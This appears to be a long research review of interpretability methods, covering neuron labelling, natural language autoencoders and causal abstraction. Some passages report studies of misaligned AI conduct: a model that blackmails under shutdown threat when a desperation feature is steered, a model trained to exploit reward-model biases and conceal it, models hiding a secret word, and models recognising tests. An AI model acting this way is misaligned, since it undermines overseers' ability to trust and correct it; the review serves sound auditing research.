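The claim that few neurons matter at a time also needs qualifying. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts.

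Goodfire's figure of 92.2% excludes the shared expert, a sub-network that processes every token. Including it raises the share of active neurons that the same rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%, though ranking all neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%. These shares are still small, but explaining one prediction of a large model would require combining a very large number of labels. The shares also don't show whether individual neurons are legible.

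Controlling one behaviour may take far fewer neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as SAE features do, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. This count isn't directly comparable with the 286,000 neurons, which have to preserve the whole prediction rather than control one aspect of it.

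### From predicting activity to explaining a role

Goodfire's best evidence that its descriptions capture something important comes from another test. The researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that another model had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage the test could have repaired. Activations predicted from an inaccurate description would not have been accurate enough to do this.

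Even so, a description could do well on this test without covering what the neuron does. For example, a description of the "John" neuron might cover only its inputs, such as "active on prompts about a password tool and a Gospel author". If this description predicts the activation a correctly, the network multiplies the predicted value by w and promotes "John" as before. That effect comes from the network's own weights, since the description only predicts when the neuron is active and how strongly.

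Knowing that the neuron promotes "John" would not tell us its role in a particular answer, because other neurons may promote the name too. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the days of the week, which share a core group of neurons, while further neurons specific to each day promote or suppress the finer distinctions. An accurate label for a core neuron, such as "weekday", might therefore not explain why the model wrote "Tuesday".

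A feature's connections to later parts of the network can help narrow down its role. In the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the colour of grass and compared two features that were active on the prompt. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE but lets each feature add to several later layers. Both features were most active on computer code about the colour green and promoted green-related tokens when the researchers applied the output layer directly to them. But inhibiting the first feature left the answer unchanged, while inhibiting the second changed it from "Green" to "Red".

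The first feature mostly fed later features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages, while the second fed features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The researchers therefore predicted that the first feature should matter when the question is about a colour code. When they asked for the code for green, inhibiting that feature did change the answer, to the code for blue. Correctly predicting an effect on a new question supports an interpretation more strongly than finding that a label fits more passages.

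Goel, Kauvar and Turner then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates by how likely each was to be that feature, and varied the information it received. To find a feature's most important connections, they weighted the connections between features by how the features are active together on real text. In the table, 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

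| Information about each feature | Average position of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Most activating passages | 0.457 |
| Passages and directly promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Passages and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With four candidates, the improvement from 0.457 to 0.355 moves the right feature from an average rank of about 2.4 to about 2.1. Passages did little better than chance partly because the researchers had chosen features whose passages looked alike. The test also covered only ten groups, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. The results suggest that downstream connections contain useful information that ordinary labels lack, but a model using those connections still often picks the wrong feature.

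The same researchers applied the method to features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, the model learns that it faces shutdown and finds evidence of an affair that it could use for blackmail. Only one candidate feature was connected to features that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others were connected to features for discussing it. Strengthening that candidate made the model resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. Without steering, the model generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The experiment therefore shows that the feature can produce blackmail when strengthened, but not that it would do so at its normal strength.

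## Text descriptions judged by whether they rebuild the activation

Explaining one prediction with labels can mean combining the labels of thousands of neurons or features. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes a whole activation in a few short paragraphs of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation without access to the original. Training rewards the pair for how closely the reconstruction matches the original.

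### How an NLA is trained

Both models start as copies of the target model, the one under study. The verbalizer gets a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation h in place of one word's embedding, and writes a text z. The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z and produces an estimate R(z). Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

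over many activations and texts. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer's output is made of separate words, so it learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a text more likely if it led to a small error. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). If one description leads to the estimate (0.8, 0.6), its error is 0.08, and if another leads to (1, 0), its error is 0.80. Training favours the first description, whichever of the two is true.

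Researchers report the explained variance, as they do for SAEs. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the verbalizer ended up writing garbled text even as the explained variance rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both models on examples. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages that break off partway and asked it what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. Claude never saw the activations, so its answers are guesses based on the text. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This step alone typically gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to this initial style.

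### Informative descriptions with false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks with known answers. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, although some gains were small. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on a classification task. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results show that the descriptions contain information, but not that they add anything to what is in the text.

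A more demanding test was to audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Reward models score a model's answers during training. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models score such recipes higher. It had learned about these biases from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. AI agents equipped with an NLA could identify this root cause without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. Some of the NLA's descriptions mentioned the Oxford study by name.

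The descriptions also contain many false claims, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a passage's themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about names and 24% about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more likely to be true, so the researchers read the descriptions for themes and repeated claims.

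They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to verify any single claim. The test covered only claims about the input text, which are much easier to check than claims about the model's own reasoning because a reader can compare them with the text.

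### A code can identify an activation without describing it

A description can be completely false and still allow a perfect reconstruction of the activation. Suppose a model has only four activations, one for each topic in the table, and the verbalizer can write only four sentences.

| Topic of the passage | Sentence in a true codebook | Sentence in a false codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | "This is about dogs" | "This is about bread" |
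| Bread | "This is about bread" | "This is about football" |
| Football | "This is about football" | "This is about copyright" |
| Copyright | "This is about copyright" | "This is about dogs" |

The reconstructor can learn either codebook, because each sentence goes with exactly one activation. There are 24 ways to pair the four sentences with the four activations, and all of them allow zero error. All four sentences are true in only one of these pairings, and all four are false in nine.

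The initial training of a real NLA favours a true codebook because it starts from Claude's guesses about the text. In summer 2026, researchers tested how much depends on those guesses. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way and another from deliberately false statements by Claude that were still related to the passage. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the NLAs' claims about 1,000 new passages. The researchers called a claim "plausible" if it was objectively true of the passage, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg use the word for explanations that people find convincing.

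| Initial guesses | Explained variance before reinforcement learning | Explained variance after | True claims before (%) | True claims after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21 | 7.6 |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.7 |

The second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were false. Even in the normal NLA, reconstruction improved while the share of true claims fell by almost two thirds.

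The false claims may not account for all of the explained variance. Claude usually quoted the passage's last word correctly even when told to make everything false, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67. The share of true claims also varies a lot between NLAs. The one for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims than the normal Qwen one, though its explained variance was lower, at 0.61.

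Reinforcement learning removes text that carries no information. When the researchers ended every initial guess with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. Because it was always the same, it couldn't help the reconstructor tell activations apart. False sentences that change with the passage can still help the reconstructor do this.

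Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and compared how closely different descriptions rebuilt the same activation. The activation's own description rebuilt it more closely than descriptions of other activations did in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another model change a single claim in the description, in one case replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original rebuilt the activation more closely than these altered versions only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), compared with 50% expected by chance.

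Changing one claim increased the reconstruction's angular error by 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to wording than to this kind of falsehood. However, Denamganaï assumed that the original description was true. Since NLAs for this model make many false claims, some comparisons may have been between two false descriptions.

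An NLA could also encode information in the exact wording of its descriptions. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on particular words. But the false codebook above could pass the same test, because a reconstructor that has learned to turn "bread" into the activation for dogs may well do the same with "loaves" or the French "pain".

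In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) used small artificial tasks where the correct description was known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. Dingeto then gave the same texts to a separately trained reconstructor. In the parts of the text that carried a code, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the false wording was a private code between two models that had trained together.

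Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the method often misses information that is in the activation. Still, probes were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic, so many of the details were probably not in the activation in a form that a simple probe can read.

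Another test on released NLAs seems to contradict this. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in a description lowered the explained variance by 0.39, while replacing its topics and style lowered it by only 0.10. Both results make sense if the details work as clues to the topic. "Bing Maps" suggests a passage about mapping software, even if the passage is about a different product. Changing one of many clues would make little difference, but changing all of them would point the reconstructor to another topic.

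### What reconstruction leaves untested

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to recover the activation, but not whether it faithfully describes the activation's role in producing the output.

A description of an activation might have two parts. The first is that the activation occurs on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would affect the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction. Changing the activation itself could distinguish these versions, because they predict different effects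 on the output.

Šekrst and Geld accept that words about an activation's role sometimes affect the reconstruction. They correctly note that such words raise the score when they move the estimate closer to h, whether or not they are true. But their conclusion that the score is "completely insensitive" to this part of a description goes too far. If true claims about a model's reasoning tend to improve the reconstruction, training will favour them on average. The deletion test found such a tendency for claims about the input text, but it did not cover claims about reasoning.

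### Whose knowledge is in the description?

Even a true description may not come entirely from the activation. A verbalizer is itself a language model, so it could recognise the topic from the activation and fill in the rest from what it learned in training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using two methods older than NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an ordinary model's prompt, while LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. Models trained to do this are also called activation oracles.

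LIT averaged 64% with Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which currency a country uses, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. The same model also scored 64% when given the original text instead of activations. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a method extracted anything from the activations that isn't in the text.

Li and colleagues then trained a target model on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods and games, with made-up names for the answers. Neither method could recover any of these facts from its activations. They also gave the facts to the verbalizer but not to the target model. A verbalizer that only reported the target's knowledge should have scored zero, but accuracy ranged from 12% to 50%. Some of this could be guessing, since each question had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes got several attempts. Even so, the verbalizers clearly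 gave answers that the target model had never learned.

NLAs may be less prone to this because nobody asks them leading questions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained verbalizers further to answer questions, rewording a question shifted scores by as much as 10%, and some answers were made up but stated confidently. But an NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, so it shares the target's knowledge. In the auditing exercise, the target had been trained on text about the fictional Oxford study, so the verbalizer could have named the study from what it had inherited from that training. The name is still useful to an auditor, but it doesn't show that the activation represented the study.

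A better test uses a verbalizer that wasn't trained on the secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. It had an NLA describe the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. The NLA had been built for the original model, so this is good evidence that the word came from the activations.

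Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found that Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's own activations than when it read the text itself. They asked it to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language, and the advantage held for almost all of the 32 ways they put the question. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the clues were there, but the descriptions made them easier for Qwen to report.

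More training on reconstruction did not always make the descriptions more informative. They became more informative about a book's period early in training and then less so, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may replace information useful to an auditor with information that better helps rebuild the activation.

### Making descriptions easier to trust

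Researchers can reward truth directly, as Bazzani and Mossing did by adding a final stage of 50 training steps in which another language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate about the text. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged. The reward also covers only claims that someone can verify, which leaves out most claims about the model's reasoning.

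Dingeto instead trains the target model so that a linear probe can read chosen facts from its activations. After this training, 44% of a new verbalizer's claims about these facts were true for Pythia-160M, a small model, compared with 6% without it. A separate probe was a more reliable check on the claims than the reconstruction score. But the method covers only facts that the researcher chose in advance. Changing the activation also had almost no effect on the model's behaviour, so the model may not use these facts even though a probe can read them.

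The best reply to the critics is that nobody has to rely on the reconstruction score. A researcher can edit a description, run both versions through the reconstructor and use the difference,

Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text),

as a steering vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this while Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had begun the second line, the description mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words such as "carrots", and steered with the difference. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared and the model often rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. The intervention worked about half the time, and some completions were odd.

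A second experiment is harder to explain by the vector simply making one word more likely, which could account for the "mouse" result. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and steering with the difference made odd answers much more common. A random vector had less effect. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

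Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captures what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the vector works like a new instruction that even numbers are penalized. As with other steering vectors, the result doesn't show that the unsteered model reached its answer in the way described. Still, they propose using the same procedure as a routine check. If editing a claim leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score doesn't support the claim. If the reconstruction changes, the researcher can steer with the difference and check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

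Descriptions can also suggest where to look for other evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated answer. They searched the training data and found such examples. Because the faulty data is itself evidence, this finding doesn't depend on whether every description was accurate.

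Such evidence is harder to find for a model's beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, using descriptions from 50 positions in each transcript. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one description that mentioned a test. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected one. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts had such a description, and both transcripts were about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic also tended to lower the share of transcripts that did.

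These comparisons support the claim that activations differ between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that the difference need not be a belief about being tested. Activations that represent artificial-looking prompts or an exam format would give the same results. The descriptions could therefore help compare how realistic two tests seem, even if "the model thinks this is a test" is the wrong account of what they detect.

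Claims about why a model gave an answer are easier to test. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, another model read the NLA's description and judged whether the mark had influenced the answer. To find out whether it had, Bazzani and Mossing removed the mark and asked Qwen the question again. Scores improved during the first 100 training steps and then stopped improving, and none of the changes to the method clearly helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

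## Matching a network to an algorithm: causal abstraction and the triviality problem

Even a true description of an activation doesn't explain how the network gets from its input to its answer. With causal abstraction, researchers first guess at that process by writing down a simple algorithm that would give the right answers. They then choose the part of the network that might hold each of the algorithm's variables, and test whether changing that part has the effect the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues call this order "what-then-where".

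A common test case is the hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does:

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

Psychologists study abstract reasoning with versions of a task that compares two pairs of shapes. The answer is "yes" when both pairs contain identical shapes or both contain different shapes. Two circles followed by two squares get a "yes", and so do a circle and a square followed by a star and a triangle. Two circles followed by a star and a triangle get a "no". Humans and chimpanzees can solve the task, but pigeons so far have not. Neural networks can learn it in a way that carries over to new objects, although some researchers doubted they could.

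The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is true if x₁ = x₂, B₂ is true if x₃ = x₄, and the answer is "yes" if B₁ = B₂. But a network could compute the answer directly from the four objects, without computing B₂ separately. Its answers would be the same, so a researcher has to look inside the network to tell which method it uses.

### One interchange intervention by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network whose weights they chose by hand to follow this algorithm. Each object is 0 or 1, and the first layer has four neurons:

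h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

If the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1. With p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄, the remaining layers compute

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q).

The network answers "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if y is larger. When exactly one pair matches, y is 0.01, and otherwise it is 0.

To test whether h₁ and h₂ together hold B₁, a researcher copies their values from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base.

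| Run | Input | h₁ to h₄ | B₁ | B₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | true | false | no |
| Source | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | false | true | no |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | false | false | yes |

The algorithm predicts this "yes" because B₁ from the source and B₂ from the base are both false. The network answers "no" to each input on its own, so the swap can't have worked by carrying over the source's answer.

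Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. In this network it is 100%. If the researcher had matched B₁ to h₁ alone, it would be 69%, compared with 50% for guessing, because five of the 16 combinations of a base pair and a source pair would fail. For example, if the source's first pair is (0, 1), the mismatch shows up only in h₂, so copying h₁ into a base with a matching first pair leaves the answer the same when the algorithm predicts a change.

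A probe would be weaker evidence, because it could read B₁ from h₁ and h₂ even if the later layers did not use either neuron. A swap would reveal this, and it also tests how the network combines B₁ with B₂. Changing B₁ from true to false should change the answer from "no" to "yes" when B₂ is false, and from "yes" to "no" when B₂ is true. A steering vector that always pushed the answer towards "yes" would fail the test when B₂ is true.

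The general definition uses two translations. One, τ, turns a state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, turns an intervention i on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(result of the network under i) = result of the algorithm under ω(i)

for every intervention that ω covers. This either holds or fails, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat IIA as a measure of how nearly it holds. An imperfect match can still be useful. If a network wrongly treats one unequal pair as equal, for example, the algorithm helps explain the mistake.

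### Learning the alignment map

Training rarely gives each variable its own neurons. Suppose that the sum of two neurons carries B₁ and their difference carries something else. If the neurons have the values (3, 1) on the base and (0, 2) on the source, the sums are 4 and 2 and the differences are 2 and −2. Taking the sum from the source and the difference from the base gives the neurons the values (2, 0). Copying either neuron alone would have changed both the sum and the difference.

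An alignment map φ does this re-coding in general. It turns an activation into an equally long list of new numbers, divided into one block for each variable and a block of unused numbers. The map must be reversible, so that after swapping a block the researcher can turn the list back into an activation:

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base) with one block taken from φ(h_source)).

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to learn φ, called distributed alignment search. The researcher fixes the algorithm and the size of each block, picks many bases and sources, and uses the algorithm to work out the answer y after each swap. Gradient descent then adjusts φ to minimise

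−Σ log p(y | base, swap),

where p is the probability that the network gives to y. The network's own weights stay fixed. The last step is to measure IIA on swaps that were not part of the training.

On hierarchical equality, searching for groups of neurons that matched the algorithm failed, but rotating the activations revealed a match. The search also found that the network's representation of "these two are equal" could not be split into representations of the two objects. This matters because a swap can transfer B₁ before the network has computed it. In the hand-built network, x₁ − x₂ is already available in the input. Copying this difference from the source while keeping the base's x₁ + x₂ gives an IIA of 100%, although the network has not yet compared anything.

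### Why unrestricted maps can match any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction allows φ to be a much more complex re-coding than a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a restriction on φ, the test cannot distinguish between algorithms that solve the same task. Under five assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it, with an IIA of 100%.

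| Assumption | Meaning | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | Someone could list all possible inputs one by one | True of text and digital images, but not of arbitrary real numbers |
| No lost information | Different inputs give different activations at every layer | Almost certain in transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding |
| Reachable answers | At every layer, each answer has some activation that leads to it | Can fail in language models in theory, but seems to hold in practice |
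| Enough room | Each variable can have its own neuron, in the right order, with a spare neuron in every layer | Likely for a large network and a small algorithm |
| Solved task | The network gives the right answer to every input | Only approximately true of most real networks |

The hand-built network breaks the second assumption because the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give h₁ = h₂ = 0. Suppose instead that a network gives each of the 16 possible inputs, numbered 1 to 16, its own activation, and that the algorithm has only one intermediate variable, B₁. Then φ can re-code the activation for input k as (k, k), where the first number stands for B₁ and the second is unused. The first number identifies the input, so it also determines whether x₁ = x₂.

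A swap with input 3 as the base and input 7 as the source gives the code (7, 3). No single input produces this code, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any activation not already assigned to another code. The algorithm specifies the answer when B₁ takes its value from input 7 and everything else comes from input 3, so we only need to choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. There are 240 such mixed codes, and infinitely many activations produce each answer.

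The full proof repeats this layer by layer, using the spare neurons to carry earlier values forward. It works even for a countably infinite set of inputs, because there are always more real numbers than codes to assign. But φ, in effect a lookup table, supplies the algorithm's answers after each swap. The network's later layers only have to turn each activation φ selects into the answer it was selected to give.

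### What trained maps can match

A lookup table can exist even if gradient descent never finds it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps on a network with three layers of 16 neurons that solved the hierarchical equality task more than 99% of the time. The objects being compared were lists of four random numbers. They tested maps that used the neurons as they were, linear maps that could rotate the activations, and non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks with up to ten layers.

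With linear maps, the IIA of the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ fell substantially in the third layer. A researcher would probably have concluded from this that the two variables were easiest to find early in the network. With the non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also reached more than 80% IIA on a network with random weights, which had not learned the task.

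One algorithm, which stores a copy of x₁ and then computes the answer in a single step, did not fit. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. The non-linear map got above 99% on its training examples when there were only 1,000 of them, but did not get above 55% when there were 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map was probably too small to store such a complicated match.

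The activations show why this match was hard to learn. At the input, the closest examples that differed in B₁ or B₂ were about twice as far apart as the closest examples that agreed on both, and in the first layer they were about 19 times as far apart. The network had squeezed together inputs that differed only in the objects they contained, which made x₁ hard to recover. So a test that uses a powerful map can still rule out an algorithm if the map's size is limited, and here the failure reflected how the network represents its inputs.

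A second task tested whether the maps could distinguish between rival algorithms. Each input has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair does too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then answers "yes" if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, then answers "yes" if both checks succeed.

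Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, so they knew which algorithm each network used. With linear maps in the second layer, the right algorithm had near-perfect IIA in both networks, while the wrong one reached about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored close to 100% in both networks. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that a powerful map can hide a real difference. The experiment is weaker evidence for linear maps in general, because the training had put each variable in its own group of neurons, where it is easy to find with a simple map.

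### Untrained language models

Sutter and colleagues also used indirect object identification, a task in which a language model completes a sentence about two people. If the text introduces Juana and Kristi and then says that Kristi gave something away, the model should name Juana as the recipient. The algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name.

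Of four Pythia models, the two larger ones (160 million and 410 million parameters) learned the task and the two smaller ones (31 million and 70 million) did not. Non-linear maps nevertheless matched the algorithm to all four. Their IIA was near-perfect at every size when the weights were random, and somewhat lower in the fully trained small models. With linear maps, by contrast, the largest model's IIA rose during training roughly in step with its performance.

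The theorem doesn't cover networks that fail the task, so these results need another explanation. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, because φ⁻¹ undoes φ. The network gives its usual answer, right or wrong, whatever the alignment map. IIA on such swaps is therefore the network's ordinary accuracy, as *Causal Abstraction* points out. A high IIA on an untrained model means that the map can produce the right answers when the base and source differ, even though the model gets many of the same questions wrong without intervention.

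Reporting a network's accuracy next to its IIA, as Sutter and colleagues do, is enough to expose these matches. It can't expose a false match in a network that has learned the task, such as the match to the wrong algorithm in the six-object experiment.

### Putnam's argument and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers had met a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to run a program. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam answered that the system's states must map onto the program's states so that changes in one mirror changes in the other. In 1988 he argued that this condition is trivial to meet, and John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. A rock warming in the sun, for example, passes through a series of physical states. If we label the first "A", the second "B" and the third "A", the rock meets the condition for running any program whose states go A, B, A.

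David Chalmers replied that a program's state has several components, and each must correspond to its own part of the physical system. The parts must also affect one another as the program requires, so that if one had been in a different state, the later states would have changed accordingly. Labelling the states of a rock after the fact doesn't meet these conditions.

An interchange intervention tests this kind of "what if". The lookup-table map passes because it has a separate number for each variable and gives the right result after every swap. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore consider the new theorem a stronger triviality argument than the old ones. Someone could still defend Chalmers by requiring the parts to be actual neurons instead of numbers that appear only after re-coding. That would rule out the lookup table, but it would also rule out the match in the trained equality network,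 which appeared only after a rotation.

### Judging a match by what it predicts

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a system can easily count as running an algorithm in this minimal sense, but they argue that a match can be real and still explain very little. Their example is a circuit that computes B₁ and, separately, the final answer C directly from all four objects. It never computes B₂, but anyone can recover B₂ by checking whether B₁ = C. To make B₁ true in the re-coded circuit, a researcher has to fix B₁ and rewire C so that it depends only on x₃ and x₄. The re-coded circuit then behaves exactly like the original algorithm, yet most people would hesitate to say that the circuit works that way.

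Geiger, Harding and Icard propose to judge a match by whether it helps predict what the system will do in new situations. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces. If the child compares the pairs and then compares the results, the same method should work for arrows pointing up and down. This requires the child's mind to handle arrows the same way as faces, which depends on how that mind works and not only on the observer's mapping. They also cite work on language models that judge whether a price lies between two numbers. Variables found with linear maps helped predict whether the models would still be right when the price was in another currency.

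Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation matters. They describe the map in their proof as a form of "extreme overfitting" and say that the theorem gives no guarantee about inputs the map has not seen. They also tested generalisation on the largest Pythia model, training the map on one set of names and testing it on another. For the model with random weights, even complex maps now failed. For the trained model, the non-linear map still had perfect IIA and the linear map did reasonably well. This is good evidence that the match to the untrained model had depended on particular names, while the match to the trained model reflected something more general.

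Ordinary held-out data would not have been enough to show this, because some maps matched the untrained equality network more than 80% of the time on new random objects. Like a powerful probe, a large enough map can learn the task itself, so the test inputs must differ in kind from those used to fit the map, for example by using new names or a new currency.

Prediction is less useful for choosing between two algorithms that both solve the task. The rival algorithms in the six-object experiment give the same answer to every possible input, so testing new inputs can't distinguish them unless the network makes mistakes. They might still predict different errors, or different changes when the network learns a related task, and Geiger, Harding and Icard say an explanation should predict the effects of further training. Sutter and colleagues tested only one algorithm on new names, so their result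 doesn't show how well such predictions would distinguish between algorithms. The reply therefore gives a good reason to reject lookup tables, but it hasn't been shown to identify the right algorithm among several that generalise.

### Are linear maps a principled restriction?

The best argument for linear maps is that they leave little room for the map to do the work. For a rotation, the result of a swap is always

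h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base),

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the variable's block. The same P applies to every pair of inputs, so the map can't pick a convenient activation for each pair, as the lookup table does. There is also evidence that networks often store information in this form. Researchers have found linear representations for arithmetic, sentiment and many other tasks, and the next layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of the activation, which makes such information easy to use.

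But the restriction is an assumption about networks that a linear search can't verify. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, can store a repeated symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. A linear map could miss a variable of this kind, so a low IIA may mean either that the algorithm is wrong or that the variable is there in another form. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such non-linear variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view because of their Pythia results, but they say they can't justify it formally and recommend deciding case by case.

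Linearity may be the wrong test for which re-codings to allow. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, proved that researchers can re-code the numbers within a block, even non-linearly, and move numbers to new positions without breaking any match between blocks and variables, as long as they keep track of which block each number belongs to. Any other re-coding breaks at least one possible match.

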